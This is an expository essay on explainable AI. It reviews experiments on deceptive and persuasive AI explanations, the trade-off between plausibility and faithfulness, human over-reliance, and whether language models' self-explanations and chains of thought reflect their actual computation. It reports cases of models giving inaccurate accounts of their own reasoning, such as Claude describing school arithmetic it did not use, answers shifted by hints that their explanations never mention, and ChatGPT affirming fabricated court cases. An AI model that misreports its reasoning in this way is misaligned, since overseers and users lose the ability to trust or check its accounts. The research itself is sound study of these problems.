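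Language models make false reasons much easier to produce. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested 1,192 Americans, about half on news headlines and the rest on trivia. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI system's feedback on each one and could then revise the rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a verdict ("This is TRUE"), while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model now several generations old.

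A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Both lowered belief in true headlines, by larger amounts. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less susceptible. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

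The quality of the argument made a difference. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true while the verdict was false. For false headlines, belief was about 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones. These readers were evidently responding to more than the mere presence of a reason, contrary to what the popular version of the photocopier study would predict.

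The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, which measured how far each rating moved in either direction. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to move when an honest system confirms the doubt, and much more when a deceptive system contradicts it. Some of the difference may therefore reflect people's initial ratings. The trivia labels also need checking, because a sample item in the paper, "The black box in a plane is black", is labeled true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive. Flight recorders are orange.

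In this experiment, "honest" means true about the world, not faithful to the model. The researchers gave GPT-3 the verdict first and had it complete "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", so even the honest explanations are justifications in Freiesleben and König's sense. The experiment shows how reasons change beliefs about headlines, but not whether users can spot a false account of how a model works.

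### Tone, evidence and format

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied which features of an explanation keep people trusting a wrong answer. They had Meta's language model Llama 3.3 explain answers to exam questions in seven styles of reasoning, with three kinds of evidence, three tones and two formats. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions with the AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong.

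Fan and colleagues stress that trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59), but those averages cover only the cases, about 65 percent, in which participants said they based their rating on the explanation. People who knew an answer was wrong would often have said they relied on their own knowledge, so the comparison excludes many of them. When participants said they relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Over all cases the averages were about 4.75 and 4.38, so participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though not well.

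How well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones depended on the question. On easy questions, trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, 4.72 against 4.52. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, but in mathematics they trusted them about a point less. Explanations appear to have the most influence when readers can't check the answer themselves and so most need a reliable explanation.

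Fan and colleagues found that citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, which is plausible and agrees with the research on neuroscience jargon. They also report that a neutral, expert-like tone persuades best, but their ranking of whole combinations supports this less than they suggest. A neutral tone appears in six of the ten most persuasive combinations and also in six of the ten least persuasive. Chance probably accounts for part of the ranking, because about 6,150 ratings of wrong answers, spread evenly over 126 possible combinations, would give each combination only about 49 ratings.

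The experiment also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added. Participants might have trusted the answers almost as much without them.

### When nobody intends to mislead

The researchers in these experiments set out to mislead people, as a dishonest lender might. Developers with good intentions can produce the same effect.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe how this could happen in text classifiers made of a selector and a predictor. Suppose a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The developers have trained the selector to highlight the words that people would highlight, to make its output easier to follow. The selector could class the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed". The predictor, which receives only "disappointed",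 would also class the review as negative. The explanation meets the usual standard of faithfulness for these systems, but it hides the word that determined the classification because the developers rewarded highlights that look human.

This hypothetical case shows why looking for bad motives isn't enough to catch misleading explanations. A regulator can punish a lender who commissions a flattering explanation. But if an engineer simply kept the method that users liked best, there may be no dishonest decision to find, and only a test of faithfulness would reveal the problem. Applicants can't tell the two situations apart because both lenders would send them a plausible explanation.

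### Should plausibility count in a method's favour?

Researchers often grade explanation methods by plausibility without asking any users. They have people mark the part of an image or text that supports the right answer, then measure how well the method's highlights overlap with it. A common measure is the area marked by both the people and the method, as a fraction of the area marked by either.

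Scoring a map by its overlap with a doctor's markings can favor a false map over a faithful one. In a hypothetical version of the X-ray case, the image is divided into 100 squares and a doctor marks 20 of them, all in the lungs, but the network relies mainly on the radiographer's marker. The score is the number of squares chosen by both the doctor and the map, divided by the number chosen by either. A faithful map that highlights 20 squares, including five of the doctor's, scores 5/35, or 0.14. A false map that highlights 15 squares, all of them the doctor's, scores 15/20, or 0.75.

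Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion. Jin and colleagues argue against evaluating explanations by plausibility, responding to six common reasons for doing so. For most of the argument, they assume that the explanations are already reasonably faithful. This still leaves a choice, because one model can have several faithful explanations that differ in plausibility.

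Supporters of the plausibility criterion say that plausible explanations are easier to understand. Jin and colleagues agree that plausibility is enough for understanding but deny that it is necessary. An applicant can understand "Your postcode counted most against you" even if they find it absurd. Supporters also say that plausible explanations make a system more transparent. But people's opinion of an explanation depends only on the explanation and what they already believe, so it doesn't measure how much of the model the explanation reveals.

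The third reason is trust. Jin and colleagues distinguish local trust, which is accepting a particular decision, from global trust in the whole system. Plausible explanations can raise local trust. But every system makes mistakes, and an explanation method tuned for plausibility will make some of them look right. Users who discover this may lose their global trust, and until they discover it, they have little to help them decide which advice to reject.

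The fourth reason is that people judge each other's explanations by plausibility, so they should judge software the same way. Jin and colleagues answer that human labels are a fair standard for a prediction, since a photograph of a husky shows a husky whoever is looking, but an explanation has to be true of a particular model, which may not decide as people do. The fifth reason is that a plausible explanation indicates that the model has learned sensible features. That may be so, but it is a strength of the model, not a reason to prefer one explanation method over another.

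Finally, Jin and colleagues respond to the argument that a plausible explanation might be a sign of a correct prediction. They say current methods do nothing to ensure this, and they want researchers to develop methods whose explanations are plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. Plausibility would then serve another goal, such as checking decisions or finding bias. The proposal resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary word-marking system and faces the same objection, that a direct warning about doubtful predictions would be more honest.

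The replies about transparency, human labels and learned features seem decisive against using plausibility to rank methods. The argument about trust establishes only that developers shouldn't tune a method for plausibility. Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading whenever it is plausible and the decision is wrong, but such an explanation can still be accurate. Suppose the points card approves an applicant with a high income and no late payments, who then loses a job and defaults. The card's reasons were sensible and its explanation was exact. Making the explanation less plausible would have required misreporting how the card scored the applicant.

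Pursuing plausibility also raises a moral objection. Jin and colleagues call it unethical when done for the sake of local trust, and Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat it as an ethical issue. People who ask why a bank refused them expect the answer to describe the actual decision. A developer who shapes the answer to satisfy them exploits that expectation, even if the refusal was correct, because satisfied applicants are less likely to look for an error and contest it. The objection is much weaker if the developer first checks that the explanation is faithful and then works only on making it readable.

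### The case for rhetoric

Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, argue that users may completely disregard an accurate explanation that doesn't take their needs into account. They mention a sales-prediction tool that only 10 percent of the sellers adopted, despite its reported accuracy of 90 percent. The people who deployed it had overlooked how the sellers worked, and checking its predictions often took extra effort, such as learning new terms or consulting technical experts.

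Liu and colleagues take their framework from Aristotle, who held that a speech persuades through its reasoning, the speaker's credibility and the audience's emotions. They sort existing designs for AI explanations by these three means of persuasion and distinguish two purposes, explaining how a system works and explaining why it merits use. They think every explanation already affects how useful and credible a system seems, so designers should shape that effect deliberately. They also think rhetoric can support appropriate trust by helping people evaluate individual decisions and judge how credible a system is.

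This is reasonable for much of what they discuss. In one of their examples, a technical rule for a self-driving car refers to a distance of under 2.5 metres, a road that is 10 percent slippery and a speed reduction of 25 percent. The plain version says that the car slows down when the vehicle ahead is close and the road is slightly slippery. A passenger doesn't need the numbers and isn't misled about why the car slowed down. A warning that a system often fails on self-employed applicants is also rhetoric if the designer words it so that loan officers take notice, and it would rightly make them trust the system less for those applicants.

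Explaining why a system merits use is harder to defend, because it assumes that the system does. The bank's network may not deserve the loan officer's confidence, and a designer trying to win adoption has little reason to say so. Liu and colleagues support their framework with design examples from earlier research. These show how an explanation can appeal to people, but not whether the appeal leads them to trust the right systems. Herman's first remedy, which puts faithfulness before any adaptation for readers, would still let designers use most of the techniques that Liu and colleagues describe. If designers scored faithfulness again after adapting the explanation, they would also know how much the changes had reduced it.

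## Whether explanations lead to better decisions

A bank may show its loan officers explanations of an AI's advice, hoping they will approve fewer borrowers who default and refuse fewer who would have repaid. But an officer can like and even understand an explanation without making better decisions. To test whether explanations help, researchers show some people only the AI's advice and others the same advice with an explanation, then compare both groups' decisions with the right answers.

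### Trust, acceptance, over-reliance and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the AI on a questionnaire. Acceptance is how much of the AI's advice they follow, right or wrong. Over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong. Decision accuracy is the share of decisions people get right. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another.

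In an invented example, a loan officer can only approve or refuse, so rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision. Without explanations, the officer accepts 85 percent of the correct advice and 45 percent of the wrong advice. With persuasive explanations, these figures rise to 95 and 75 percent. If the AI is right with probability p, and the officer accepts a share a of its correct advice and a share w of its wrong advice, then

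accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

| AI is right | Explanations | Advice accepted | AI errors caught per 100 decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 77% | 11 of 20 | 79% |
| 80% | Yes | 91% | 5 of 20 | 81% |
| 60% | No | 69% | 22 of 40 | 73% |
| 60% | Yes | 87% | 10 of 40 | 67% |

The explanations add 10 points of acceptance when the advice is right and 30 when it is wrong, so they improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than 75 percent of the time. A bank that tested them while its model was 80 percent accurate would see a gain of two points and might keep them. If a recession later reduced the model's accuracy to 60 percent, the same explanations would lower the officers' accuracy by six points. The officers would also have trouble noticing the model's decline, because with explanations they catch fewer than half as many of its errors as before.

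Measuring trust or understanding does not avoid this problem. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns against judging explanations by how well people predict the AI's output or how much they say they trust or like it. Buçinca and colleagues found that neither measure predicted how well people made decisions with the AI's help.

### Experiments before 2026

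In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether people working with an AI do better when they see explanations of its predictions. Participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were favourable. Some saw only the model's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the data in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) and found that the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Other researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that explanations can cause over-reliance on AI.

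Buçinca and colleagues tried a different approach in the same year, using "cognitive forcing functions". These are interface features that make people think for themselves, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. This reduced over-reliance, but Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that it helped most among people who already tended to reason things through. It also warns that users of consumer products usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if the effort improves their decisions. The StarCraft players in the DARPA study benefited from reading explanations aloud and reflecting on them, but they were following a researcher's instructions, and a loan officer with forty applications to review might skip that step.

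Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI when they made its answers easy to check. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an earlier experiment in which explanations did not make checking easier. Participants answered questions about a passage with help from an AI, which supplied a summary and an explanation. Vasconcelos noted that checking the AI's answer by studying these was as hard as reading the passage, so it was unsurprising that people simply accepted the answer.

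People may also ignore the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants' attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was, contrary to the initial assumption that they would study every explanation with equal care. An officer may therefore barely examine an explanation that fits what they already think, even if they and the AI are making the same mistake.

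Even a good explanation can't improve a decision if people choose not to read it, and sometimes they have a reason not to. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could ask why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, and the answer might have shown that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to find out, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment.

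### Explanations written by a language model

Most early studies used highlighted words, feature scores or similar examples. Language models can instead write a fluent paragraph supporting any prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Martens and colleagues (2025) that turned SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93 percent of cases, and most understood the model much better. But the stories did not change how often users agreed with the AI.

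Marusich and colleagues tested whether such paragraphs improve decisions. Half of their 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course, using a table of facts such as study time and earlier failures. The other half judged whether someone earned more than a certain income, using facts such as age and education. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now well behind the best, supplied a prediction for every case. It was right about 67 to 69 percent of the time for students and 72 to 76 percent for incomes, measured on the larger sets of cases from which the researchers drew their questions.

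For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to be neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Each person made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each and learned whether they had been right.

People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of presentation (p = 0.44), and neither did the link between their confidence and their accuracy. They followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was close to significant for somewhat persuasive explanations and tapered off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive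 explanations would make people follow the AI more often and lower their accuracy, but the results supported neither prediction.

Marusich and colleagues then separated the cases GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions as much as that of right ones, and sometimes more, so people became worse at telling the two apart. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation, but the result matches the pattern in the invented loan example.

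Explanations may still have had an effect when an experiment finds no significant difference in accuracy, because such a result is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Suppose the AI is right 70 percent of the time and explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice by five points. Accuracy should then rise by 2 points, with 3.5 gained from accepting more right advice and 1.5 lost from accepting more wrong advice. With 80 people in each condition making 20 decisions each, chance alone would typically move the difference between two conditions by about 1.6 points, so the experiment could easily miss a 2-point gain.

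Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI, as were 25 of the 80 who saw neutral explanations. In the two persuasive conditions, only 18 and 19 people were more accurate than the AI, though these differences were not statistically significant. People also took much longer to decide after extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the full text had appeared.

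Each explanation supported the prediction GPT-4o had actually made. The researchers prompted the model for its prediction first and its reasons second, and they did not test whether the reasons matched how it had reached the prediction. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people read plausible explanations whose faithfulness is unknown, which is also the kind most chatbot users read.

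### Screening proposals for a health prize

People judging unfamiliar students online have little reason to care about the result. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which participants had more at stake. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for improving access to health care, all real entries to a contest run by MIT Solve, an initiative that supports projects for social good. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendations to pass or fail a proposal, and a third saw the recommendations with a written rationale.

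Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. They followed the AI's recommendations 12 points more often when it explained them on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, but explanations made no significant difference on objective criteria, which could be settled with facts. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations made people more likely to follow them but did not improve performance. People were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, and there were signs that the rationales led them to reject more of the unconventional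 proposals with high potential.

The researchers have since stated the result more strongly. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes them as finding that unexplained recommendations improved decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance". According to the 2025 abstract, however, both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone. The two accounts differ on whether explained recommendations were better than no AI, but in both, adding the explanation did not help.

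Wright also reports that the rationales substantially increased false negatives, meaning rejections of proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The rationales suppressed what the researchers call "productive overrides", cases in which a person correctly goes against the AI. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology company Okoone, says that the rationales also reduced false positives, and that people agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time whether or not it gave reasons. If those second-hand figures are right, the explanations changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed.

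Trading one kind of error for the other matters because their consequences differ. A weak proposal that passes an early screening faces further review, but a strong one that fails may get no second chance. A bank screening for fraud might accept the same shift towards caution, since it can release a blocked payment after a phone call. The experiment also measures quality by agreement with the panel, which can be wrong about which projects will succeed, particularly unconventional ones.

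### Doctors, patients and job applicants

Experts and non-experts responded alike in the screening experiment, but they responded differently in a *Nature Medicine* study of skin lesion diagnosis, described in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed lesions from photographs with different forms of help: an AI prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation by a language model, or example pictures of similar conditions.

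When the AI was right, its prediction with an explanation improved lay people's accuracy by a reported 13.4 percent, more than either of the other forms of help. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with the explanation and by 14.6 percent with the prediction alone. Explanations also often made lay people more confident, including in wrong answers. Some explanations were deliberately poor, but they cited features that are hard to see in a photograph, and readers without medical training could not dispute them.

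Physicians were harder to mislead. The AI made them more accurate overall, by 17.7 percent with explanations and 25.8 percent without. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that explanations hurt physicians, but there was no sign that they improved diagnoses either. Explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This could be useful in practice, because a doctor who is rightly unsure can order a test or refer the patient.

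In many decisions, people can accept advice partially. A manager who would have scored a job applicant higher than an algorithm's 50 may settle on 60. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied this kind of adjustment using data they collected from 218 people in 2022. Each participant read six applicants' CVs along with an algorithm's rating of each applicant's suitability. Three ratings were accurate, and three were 40 percent lower than they should have been. Half of the participants also saw explanations for the ratings.

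Hunsicker and colleagues expected the explanations to help people notice inaccurate ratings. For example, a participant might read that the algorithm had marked an applicant down for lack of experience, then see ten years of experience on the CV. Participants did partly correct the inaccurate ratings, but those who saw explanations corrected them less. Explanations made little difference when the ratings were accurate. All the inaccurate ratings were too low, so the experiment can't show whether people are equally reluctant to correct ratings that are too high.

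The most consistent result across these studies is that explanations make people follow wrong advice more often, with physicians the main exception. On average, explanations change accuracy little or not at all. This agrees with a review by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), cited by Marusich and colleagues, and a more recent meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues. Both reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations did not reliably improve decisions over the AI's advice alone.

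### Can people check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a reason for this record in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI make better decisions together than either would alone, requires the person to rely on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with this only if it lets the person verify the recommendation, and they think most explanations do not.

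Some explanations help people check whether an AI's answer is right. In Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a simulated AI misidentified a photograph of churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Its explanation included pictures of the food it had identified, so anyone who compared them with the photograph could see the error. Often, though, people can easily check the reason given but have no way to check the answer. If the explanation is "Your debt ratio counted most against you", a loan officer can confirm that the applicant's debt ratio is 42 percent, but this does not establish that the applicant will default.

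This account fits Marusich and colleagues' results well. Their participants could see from the table that a student studied for five to ten hours a week, so they could easily confirm an explanation that mentioned the hours, but they could not determine from the table whether the student would pass. Most of the predictions that banks, courts and employers buy can't be confirmed at the time of the decision either, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations of such predictions will seldom help anyone catch errors, however well written they are.

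The contest screeners provide a closer test because the same people judged both kinds of criteria. Rationales increased compliance on the subjective criteria, where screeners had nothing to check them against, but had no significant effect on the objective ones. Lane and colleagues also tracked the screeners' mouse movements to measure engagement. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who engaged more deeply overrode it more often, particularly if the recommendation came with a rationale. When the grounds were subjective, those who engaged more deeply agreed with the AI more often. The screeners chose how much attention to pay, so the tracking data cannot show that attention caused the overrides, but the pattern is what we would expect if verifiability matters. Verifiability may also explain why expertise did not help, since experts cannot verify matters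 of taste either.

The skin lesion study only partly fits this account. As the account implies, lay people could not verify the explanations and were misled by them. Physicians could check an explanation against the photograph and their own knowledge, and they resisted bad advice, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. Perhaps a physician who can verify a description of a lesion can usually diagnose the lesion without the description.

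A more serious difficulty is that people who can check an answer may not do so. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants had the CVs in front of them and could have checked the ratings, yet explanations drew them towards the wrong scores. A convincing explanation may persuade people that they don't need to check. The 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests that Fok and Weld's account holds only if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task from scratch. Chan's lending officers suggest that people must also want to know if the AI is wrong.

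Guo and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that an explanation can be useful without being verifiable, because it can also help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge. A note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants does not let an officer verify any particular prediction, but it gives the officer reason to look harder at those files and give more weight to what the applicant said in the interview. Marusich and colleagues reported experimental support for this in 2024, finding that people made better decisions when they were told how uncertain a classifier was than when they saw only its prediction.

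In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found that highlighting the words LIME scored as important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 10), although random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer. A likely reason for the gain is that participants were poor at spotting fake reviews, so anything that led them to follow the more accurate AI more often would have helped. This gain is not complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and following the AI more often would lower accuracy if the AI were worse than the person.

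Fok and Weld's account therefore works best as a theory of how people catch an AI's errors. It explains why ordinary explanations so rarely help people catch them, and why they do the most harm when the reader has nothing to check. But the account is too strict as a rule about which information can improve a decision.

### How much an explanation could help

An experiment may find that explanations made no difference because the explanations were bad, because people ignored them, or because there was no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell these causes apart. Jessica Hullman, a coauthor, discusses the work in a blog post titled *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, she complains about missing objectives. She adds that without a specified task, researchers cannot judge how large an improvement was possible.

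The method starts with a decision problem, for which researchers list the available actions and the possible states of the world. The person deciding does not know which state is the true one. Researchers also need a score for each combination of action and state, and data on how often each state occurs and what information comes with it. In one of the paper's examples, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The score is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it finds none, and a fixed value ε between 0 and 1 if there is no biopsy. A physician who wants the highest average score should order the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds ε.

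The next step is to imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the statistics and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let R₀ be this ideal decision-maker's average score without any information about the individual case, and let R_X be the score with all the facts of the case. R_H is the score when the ideal decision-maker sees only what a real person decided without the explanation. Finally, B₁ and B₀ are the average scores that real people achieve with and without the explanation. Guo and colleagues define three values:

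theoretic value = R_X − R₀

human-complementary value = R_X − R_H

behavioural value = B₁ − B₀

The theoretic value measures how much the facts of a case matter to the decision. The human-complementary value is the part of it that people are not already using. The behavioural value measures what people actually gained from the explanation, and it is the only one of the three that requires an experiment with the explanation.

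Suppose that 70 percent of a bank's applicants would repay, and a correct decision scores 1. Approving everyone gives R₀ = 0.70. An ideal reader of the files would be right 85 percent of the time, and the bank's officers, who see the AI's prediction but no explanation, are right 80 percent of the time. The theoretic value is the ideal reader's advantage over approving everyone, 0.15, and the human-complementary value is the ideal reader's advantage over the officers, 0.05. If explanations raise the officers' accuracy to 81 percent, they add one of the five possible points, and the bank has reason to look for a better explanation or to train its officers. At another bank, where even an ideal reader would be right only 81 percent of the time, the same one-point gain would be the largest possible from the files.

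An ideal decision-maker never benefits from this kind of explanation, because the software computes it from the facts of the case and the model's prediction, and the decision-maker has already extracted everything from those. It is reasonable to assume that real people miss things in the file, so explanations may help them, but the benefit depends on what a particular group of users tends to miss. A measure of the model's reliability can add information that is not in the file. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such measures as part of explainable AI.

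For the biopsy problem, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays and set ε at 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information about the patient, so there was room for explanations to help. They then asked how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each explanation alone. Pictures of similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores, but all of them conveyed far less than the full record, and none added much to the physicians' decisions. However, the researchers inferred those decisions by applying rules to the radiology reports, rather than using real ones.

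Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments shows how their framework can explain conflicting results. In the fake-review task, people's own judgements contained little useful information, which left a lot of room for improvement, and accuracy rose. In Bansal and colleagues' review task, the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the disappointing result in that task.

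That goes a little too far. They also argue that an explanation can help indirectly, by drawing attention to something in the review that the reader had overlooked, and measuring only the information in the explanation misses this benefit. They acknowledge that ranking explanations by their information content may not reflect how well they work in practice. A low human-complementary value for the whole case does rule out this indirect benefit, so it is the better reason to cancel an experiment, though a high value shows only that a benefit is possible.

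The method can also reveal when people are leaving information unused. In another test, the researchers prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B, to stand in for human decision-makers. Its task was to tell whether someone had trained another model on toxic comments, using up to five of that model's most important internal features as the explanation. An ideal decision-maker gained nothing after the third feature. Qwen3-14B's decisions improved by 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, still well short of what was possible. Since the information was already there, adding features was probably the wrong remedy, and Guo and colleagues suggest training people to use them better.

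Applying any of this requires right answers to compare decisions with, and enough past cases to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could learn from them. Banks eventually find out whether approved borrowers repay, but they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have. People may also know things that are not in the data. Guo and colleagues account for this by giving the ideal decision-maker the person's decisions as well as the data. If the ideal decision-maker's score rises, the person evidently knew something that the data did not contain.

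These values do not depend directly on faithfulness. An explanation that misreports the model but leads officers to better decisions would score well, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary word-marking system would. Guo and colleagues accept this because they regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people. They may be right about a loan officer whose only aim is to predict repayment. But a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision needs a true account of it, and a regulator looking for discrimination needs one even more.

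A reader of Hullman's blog raised a related problem, in which a loan officer learns from an explanation that the AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan in response. If decisions are scored only on repayment, the explanation may have made this one worse. The reader thought it might still be right to provide the explanation, because the officer cares about more than repayment. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly.

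## When language models explain themselves

LIME and SHAP are separate from the network they explain, and a formula defines what their scores measure. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write its own explanations. If a bank uses one to assess loan applications, the model can reject an application and then write a paragraph citing the applicant's debt ratio as the reason. That paragraph is a self-explanation, the model's own written account of why it gave an answer.

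Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjust it to produce responses that people rate highly. Both stages favour explanations that read like good human ones. Developers don't compare the explanations with the computation behind the answer at either stage, so any faithfulness is a by-product. Herman feared that researchers would gradually come to favour whatever explanations users liked, and developers build that preference into language models through this training.

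### Explanations written after the answer

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's accounts of its own outputs are not explanations of the model. When a user asks for the reasons behind an output, the software runs the model again on a text that now includes the request, and the model again predicts suitable words. To report how it produced the first output, the model would need information about the weights, internal quantities or training data involved, which Sarkar holds it cannot access. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may make the two more consistent, but it does not give the model this information.

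Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. He thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous a word because it implies some introspection. As a warning, he describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases. The false reply was about a court case rather than the model's workings, but it shows why a model's defence of its own output is not independent evidence.

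*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct example, citing research by Lindsey and colleagues that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked with approximate values, something near 36 plus something near 60, while other parts calculated more exactly. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That method correctly gives 95, but it isn't the one the network used.

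Sarkar's argument shows that nothing guarantees a faithful self-explanation, but it doesn't rule one out. The second run uses the same weights as the first, so whatever made the debt ratio count heavily in the refusal might also make the model more likely to mention that ratio in its explanation. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

### Chains of thought written before it

Many models now write a chain of thought before the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. A model asked for its perimeter typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Every word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so the written 13 can help produce the 30. An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it.

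But a text can affect the answer without being a full record of what caused it. The network runs through all its layers to produce each word, and only that word is visible. Barez and colleagues describe a pattern that Arcuschin and colleagues documented, in which a model writes that a triangle's third side is 16, never corrects this, and later adds 13 instead and gives the right perimeter. Following the written steps would have given 33, so some of the work must have happened outside the text.

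Most users don't see the original chain of thought either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A summary can omit parts of the chain of thought, which may already be incomplete.

### The hint test

Researchers cannot list all the causes of a model's answer, so they usually test its explanation by adding a cause themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

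1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A).
3. Keep the questions on which the answer switched to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the hint.

If the hint changes 60 answers and 15 of the explanations mention it, the score is 25 percent. The remaining 45 explanations give other reasons for answers that, as far as the researchers can tell, the model would not have chosen without the hint.

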